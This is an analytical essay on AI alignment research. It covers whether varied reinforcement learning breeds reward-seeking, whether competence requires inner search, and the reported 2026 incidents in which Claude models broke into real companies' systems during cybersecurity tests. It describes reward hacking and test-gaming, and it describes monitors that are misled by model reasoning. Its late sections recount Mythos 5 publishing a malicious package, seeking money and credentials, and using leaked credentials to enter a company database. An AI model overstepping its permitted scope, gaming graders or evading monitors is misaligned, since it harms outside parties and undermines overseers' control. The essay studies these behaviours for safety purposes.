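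vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always measurably increase reward-seeking. The failed reproduction neither supports nor refutes the claim about variety, because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in much more than the range of tasks they trained on.

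*Physics of RL* proposes a more informative experiment. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, and train a language model to reason that way some of the time. They would then run reinforcement learning on each environment separately and on sets of different sizes. If the toy model is right, a weaker initial tendency to reason about reward should be enough with more environments. Keeping the total training the same for every set would also test the prediction about fixed computing power. The paper describes existing training runs as nearly hopeless for this purpose, because too many things change in them at once.

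### Other traits that could spread in the same way

Nothing in the equations is specific to reward-seeking, so the same process could spread traits that developers want.

OpenAI researchers tested this in 2026 by using reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from areas such as health, science and education. Across more than 50 tests of good behaviour, the trained model did better on over 80 per cent than a model given the same amount of computation without this training.

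*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model. After 100 training steps, the good behaviour extended to subjects that the training hadn't covered, and the model kept to it better when prompted to adopt a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

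These experiments show that varied reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour, which counts against the claim that it must lead to reward-seeking. But if the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeker will be honest too, and will probably do well on tests of honesty. *Physics of RL* points out that a reward-seeker might even behave well without a grader, if it keeps considering what a good grader would want. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the models with beneficial training would show how far their honesty depends on believing that graders reward it.

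Some widely useful traits are not goals. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example. Training reinforces it in many environments because it helps with physics problems, budgets and computer programs, but being good at arithmetic doesn't make it a model's goal. Checking one's work and reading instructions carefully are also useful almost everywhere.

Such skills also weaken the case for expecting reward-seeking because they improve the attempts in which the model doesn't think about reward. If even a tenth of each gain in local skill carried over to every other environment in the worked case, reward-seeking would end below 2 per cent however many environments there were, because local skill would catch up too soon. The essay's simulations are more favourable to reward-seeking, but we can't assume that reward-seeking has an advantage over general competence.

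A model may also learn separate policies for environments it can tell apart. It might reason about hidden tests when writing code and about the user's feelings in conversation, with neither habit affecting the other. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, rather than a trait it has or lacks. In the worked case, if only 1 per cent of a change in the tendency to reason about reward carried over between environments, the critical diversity would rise from 27 to about 2,500.

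A model is more likely to develop machinery that serves all its training environments if developers mix them in every batch. If they instead train it on one kind of task for a long time and then switch to another, the model could replace one strategy with the next. A large network also has room to keep many strategies, if something in the input shows which to use.

Even if training produces a general motivation that earns reward everywhere, that motivation need not be a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that selection favours about equally. A model might instead score well in training because it wants its current behaviour to become more common, or because it wants developers to choose it for release. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise, partly because developers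 can make well-intentioned behaviour score nearly as well. One way to do this is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so a model that exploits it is still following instructions.

The differences between these motivations would matter after training. A model that seeks a high score has a reason to satisfy any grader it believes is present, whereas a model that seeks to be released has that reason only while the grade can affect the developers' decision. Once they have decided, it might behave differently.

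## What risk remains if general competence does not require search

If the agent-like structure conjecture were false, some reasons to worry about general AI systems would disappear, but others would remain. For example, reward-seeking could spread through training whether or not competent systems contain search.

If general competence does not require search, training for it could still produce inner optimizers, though it would not be guaranteed to. Some networks trained to play Sokoban already contain small planners.

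The remaining risk depends on what produces the competence. There are three main possibilities, and a real system could combine them:

- Heuristics alone. The system has a very large stock of rules and no process that compares plans.
- Search without a standing goal. The system plans, but only for whatever goal the current request supplies. This is compatible with Wentworth's version of the conjecture but not with Altair's, which also requires a representation of the system's own values.
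- Agency in a larger system. The trained network doesn't plan far ahead or keep a goal, but a program that runs it again and again with a memory and tools does both.

### Competence from shallow circuits

The most hopeful case for heuristics alone is an argument from March 2026. Someone told in 2019 what language models would be able to do by early 2026 might have expected ruthless, almost uncontrollable optimizers, but the models mostly don't behave like that. The argument's proposed explanation is that a language model resembles a giant lookup table in which each entry is a small circuit instead of a fixed answer.

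The circuits have to be shallow because the network has a fixed number of layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this as, roughly, the longest chain of basic operations a model can perform without writing an intermediate result as text. For a standard transformer, the depth is about

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

after rounding both logarithms up. Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each word inside the network, and n is the length of the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers, uses 12,288 numbers per word and reads up to 2,048 words or parts of words, so its depth is 96 × 84, or 8,064. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000.

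A network can still hold many circuits because they can overlap. It can spread each feature over many neurons and compute with features in that form. In one mathematical construction, a single layer detects, to a close approximation, which pairs of m features are active together, using a number of neurons that grows only about as fast as m^(2/3). With a thousand times as many features, there are about a million times as many pairs, but the layer needs only about a hundred times as many neurons.

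Something in the network still has to choose which circuit to use in each situation. On this view, that choice is also shallow and relies on features the network can recognize immediately. That would explain why models often seem to try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to work out a better plan. It would also explain why misbehaviour such as cheating on tests has tended to look opportunistic, with little effort to hide it afterwards and no larger plan behind it.

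On the hopeful view, ordinary safety training can align the circuits one by one, strengthening the good ones and weakening or deleting the bad ones. No shallow circuit optimizes hard enough to find the strange, extreme solutions people fear from powerful optimizers. The argument includes an admittedly very speculative guess that a trillion-parameter model has fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them. Alignment would then mostly require enough computing power.

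Even if the circuits are real, training may not be able to adjust them separately. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each hold 16 trillion bits, so training could switch at most 16 trillion circuits on or off independently. If there are more circuits than that, weakening one must affect others.

It is also unclear what it would mean to align a circuit that adds two numbers or recalls a fact. Harm can come from combining circuits that are harmless separately. Reading a file, recognizing a password and filling in a login form are useful skills, but an agent that does them in that order may be breaking into someone's account. A thousand circuits allow 10³⁰ sequences of ten, far too many to check during training.

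*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar view more testable by claiming that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should affect models' performance more than people's. For example, a small change to the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. *Against LLM reductionism* cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms, which would help them with unfamiliar tasks. The theory's implications depend on what counts as "sufficiently similar". If a model solves a new problem by combining ten familiar steps, a defender of the theory can say that each step was in the training data, but a dangerous plan could also consist of ten familiar steps.

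Critics of the shallow-circuits argument also questioned its claim that little information passes from one word to the next. A single word carries only about ten bits, but a transformer can also read the internal activity it computed for earlier words. Later layers can therefore use an early layer's result even if it never appears in the text. This gives the model much more working memory than the words alone provide. It doesn't allow deeper computation, though, because information moves up a layer each time it is passed along this way, and the network soon runs out of layers.

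Written reasoning does allow deeper computation, including search, and the argument includes the caveat that this may make its whole picture irrelevant. People can read written reasoning, but they would lose that ability if developers let models feed their internal states back into themselves without converting them to words. A model with GPT-3's depth that took 1,000 such steps would reach a depth of about 8 million with no readable intermediate steps. Redwood Research notes that the written reasoning of OpenAI's model Astra is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. The cause is unclear, but Redwood considers a deeper architecture consistent with the public evidence.

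### Harm without an inner search

Matthew Barnett argues in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) that a system can competently do the wrong thing even if it is only a set of rules. His example is a simulated lunar lander. In training, the landing pad is always red, although the pair of flags around it is what makes it a landing pad. The lander learns to fire its two thrusters unequally when red ground is to one side, and to fire both at 35 per cent when red ground is directly below. If the landing pad is later blue and a crater is red, the lander steers skilfully into the crater.

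The lander located the red ground accurately, and its rules don't refer to landing pads. It therefore wasn't mistaken about the landing pad, and more information about the terrain would not change where it goes.

A lunar lander poses little threat, so Barnett imagines the same kind of rules choosing among far more powerful subroutines, such as ones that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search, but the failure would come from the outer rules, which would have started a working search for the wrong thing.

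Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with an objective that the rules select. He also thought, though he was quite uncertain, that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous would need optimization somewhere. Barnett objected that one can invent an objective for any set of rules, and that doing so often explains nothing. Suppose someone has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Describing them as following a rule is simpler than describing them as maximizing the probability of that odd pattern of careers.

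Barnett expects safety tools that look for one well-defined objective to fail on such a system. Hubinger thinks people could understand the system's rules fairly easily, unless the rules themselves depend on the system's own optimization, as human goals seem to. Hubinger is surely right about a system with three rules for thrusters, but Barnett's worry is more convincing for one with millions of overlapping rules.

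*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that AI systems able to automate large scientific projects will be well described as acting to achieve goals, because such projects succeed or fail by their outcomes and keep running into new kinds of obstacles. This claim is about behaviour, so it could be true of a system that does no search. If heuristics alone could overcome all those obstacles, the absence of search would give little reassurance.

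### Whether capable models fail consistently

A system made of many heuristics might also fail in a different way each time, without heading anywhere in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' errors are by giving them the same tasks at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

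The researchers tested several reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though these were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter result was less clear.

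In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the transformers got larger. They conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

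This is weak evidence for such a broad forecast. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it doesn't depend on how much error there is. A model that gives a wrong answer at random once in a million attempts has an error-incoherence of 99.9999 per cent. The essay also notes that the small transformers in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing something else. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

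*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another reason why longer reasoning goes with less consistent answers. A long argument may make more answers look plausible than a short one, whichever model writes it. A model that is inconsistent on average may also become more consistent in some roles. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that a suitable prompt can make language models act like more goal-directed characters.

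Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that a wrong objective will become the main source of error as models improve, because more capable models will follow it more consistently. Their results therefore are no reason to worry less about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

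### Models that broke into real systems

Some failures in 2026 were serious and fairly consistent. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was asked to find a secret by hacking a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In one incident, the model attacked the same real company in all four runs.

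Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. To open an account there, it tried many email providers and searched for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to buy one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

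Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated. But when Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still acted outside the test about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

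Claude Opus 4.7's failure is more like the lander's. The model recognized that it was attacking a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because its site was reachable from the exercise network and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. In training and testing exercises, these may usually be reliable signs that a target belongs to the exercise, as red paint was a reliable sign for the lander. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but when a banner forbade access, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the site fell from about 69 to 23 per cent. With an explicit note from the operator, it fell to zero.

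Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, so the behaviour looks more like search without a standing goal than pursuit of a hidden one. An internal research model involved in another incident also seemed willing to stop. When Anthropic replayed its run with an option to end the task without penalty, the model took that option every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline.

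Some of Mythos 5's persistence seems to have come from the transcript of its own earlier actions. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Twice during the original run, the software replaced the transcript with a summary. The share of answers in which the model admitted possible real-world harm fell to near zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40 per cent after the second. The network's weights didn't change during the run, so the difference must have come from the text the model was reading. This supports treating the model and its memory as one system.

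None of this shows how the models chose their actions. Anthropic mostly changed what the models read and recorded what they did. It also used a tool that translates internal activity into text. In 19 per cent of the actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool can produce false translations. Nor did it find a single cause in the model's training. The behaviour could have come from an internal search for ways to finish the task, from a habit of continuing whatever the transcript had begun, or from both. Nobody showed that these methods would detect a standing goal, so failing to find one is only modest evidence that there was none.

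### Which dangers need search or a standing goal

In the table below, "ordinary misgeneralization" means any bad behaviour caused by applying learned rules where they don't fit, including the simple breakdowns that *Goal Misgeneralization* excludes from its definition. "Coherent pursuit" means the system keeps working towards the same wrong outcome when its circumstances change.

| Danger | Does it need search? | Does it need a standing goal? |
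|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misgeneralization | No | No |
| Reward hacking | No, since training can reinforce a trick that the system found by accident | No |
| Coherent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations | Not if the situations are similar enough for rules to work; whether a wide range requires search is what the conjecture is about | Only if the pursuit continues from one task to the next |
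| Strategic deception | Probably, if the system has to work out what a particular person will believe; not for repeating a familiar lie | Only if the deception serves an aim beyond the current task |
| Power-seeking | Only for finding new ways to gain power | Only for accumulating power across tasks |

Ordinary misgeneralization and reward hacking can occur without search or a lasting goal, so disproving the conjecture would not reduce either risk. It would most weaken the concern that a system could behave well throughout training because it plans to pursue its own aims after release, because such a system must have a lasting aim and choose its present behaviour for the sake of a distant result.

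A system could seek power repeatedly without having a standing goal of its own, because money, access and information help with so many tasks. Mythos 5 looked for money and other people's credentials, apparently just to finish the exercise it had been given.

The search or the goal could also be outside the network. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay pointed to ants, which find things as a colony through behaviour spread across many individuals, whether or not any single ant searches. In rare conditions, the same behaviour makes them march in a circle until they die. An AI agent could similarly get a standing goal from a notes file that it reads at the start of every session. If the file contained the line "keep the service running at all costs", the agent could pursue that aim for months, even if its network had no lasting goal.

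### Which precautions would still help

Eric Drexler has proposed building many separate AI services that together do what a single general system would. If varied training encourages inner optimizers, they should be less likely to arise in services with narrow tasks. This reason for keeping services narrow would be weaker if generality didn't lead to search, but each service would still meet fewer unfamiliar situations, and developers could still give it access only to what its job requires.

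The lander had only one task, so narrow training would not have saved it. And if a company connects research, programming and payment services through a shared memory, the combined system may be able to do things the separate services can't.

Restricting access is a different precaution from restricting training. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But many useful agents need the internet. In a separate test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

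Looking for a goal inside the model is the research approach that depends most on the conjecture that training for generality produces inner optimizers. If researchers found a standing goal, they might be able to predict the system's behavior in untested situations. If they found none, the system could still fail in a new situation, for example by steering into a red crater. If the system searches for whatever users request, researchers would learn more from examining how it interprets requests and which methods it considers acceptable than from looking for a standing goal.

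Behavioural tests don't depend on the conjecture, because they can reveal harmful actions whatever produces them, but they can't cover every input. *Behavior versus structure* warns that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, and the same is true of good behaviour. If competence comes from many separate rules, good results for one rule may be weak evidence about the rest.

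Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its tests before release, which never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in the real world.

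| Precaution | Heuristics alone | Search without a standing goal | Agency in a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting tasks | Reduces unfamiliar situations, but rules can still misfire | Reduces the goals and methods available to the search | Helps little if someone connects the services |
| Looking for a goal inside the model | May find only a mass of rules | May find the current request and how the model interprets it | Misses goals stored in notes or instructions |
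| Testing behaviour | Has to cover many rules separately | Has to cover many requests and obstacles | Has to include the memory, the tools and long runs |

Developers can also monitor systems as they run, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic showed it only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning.
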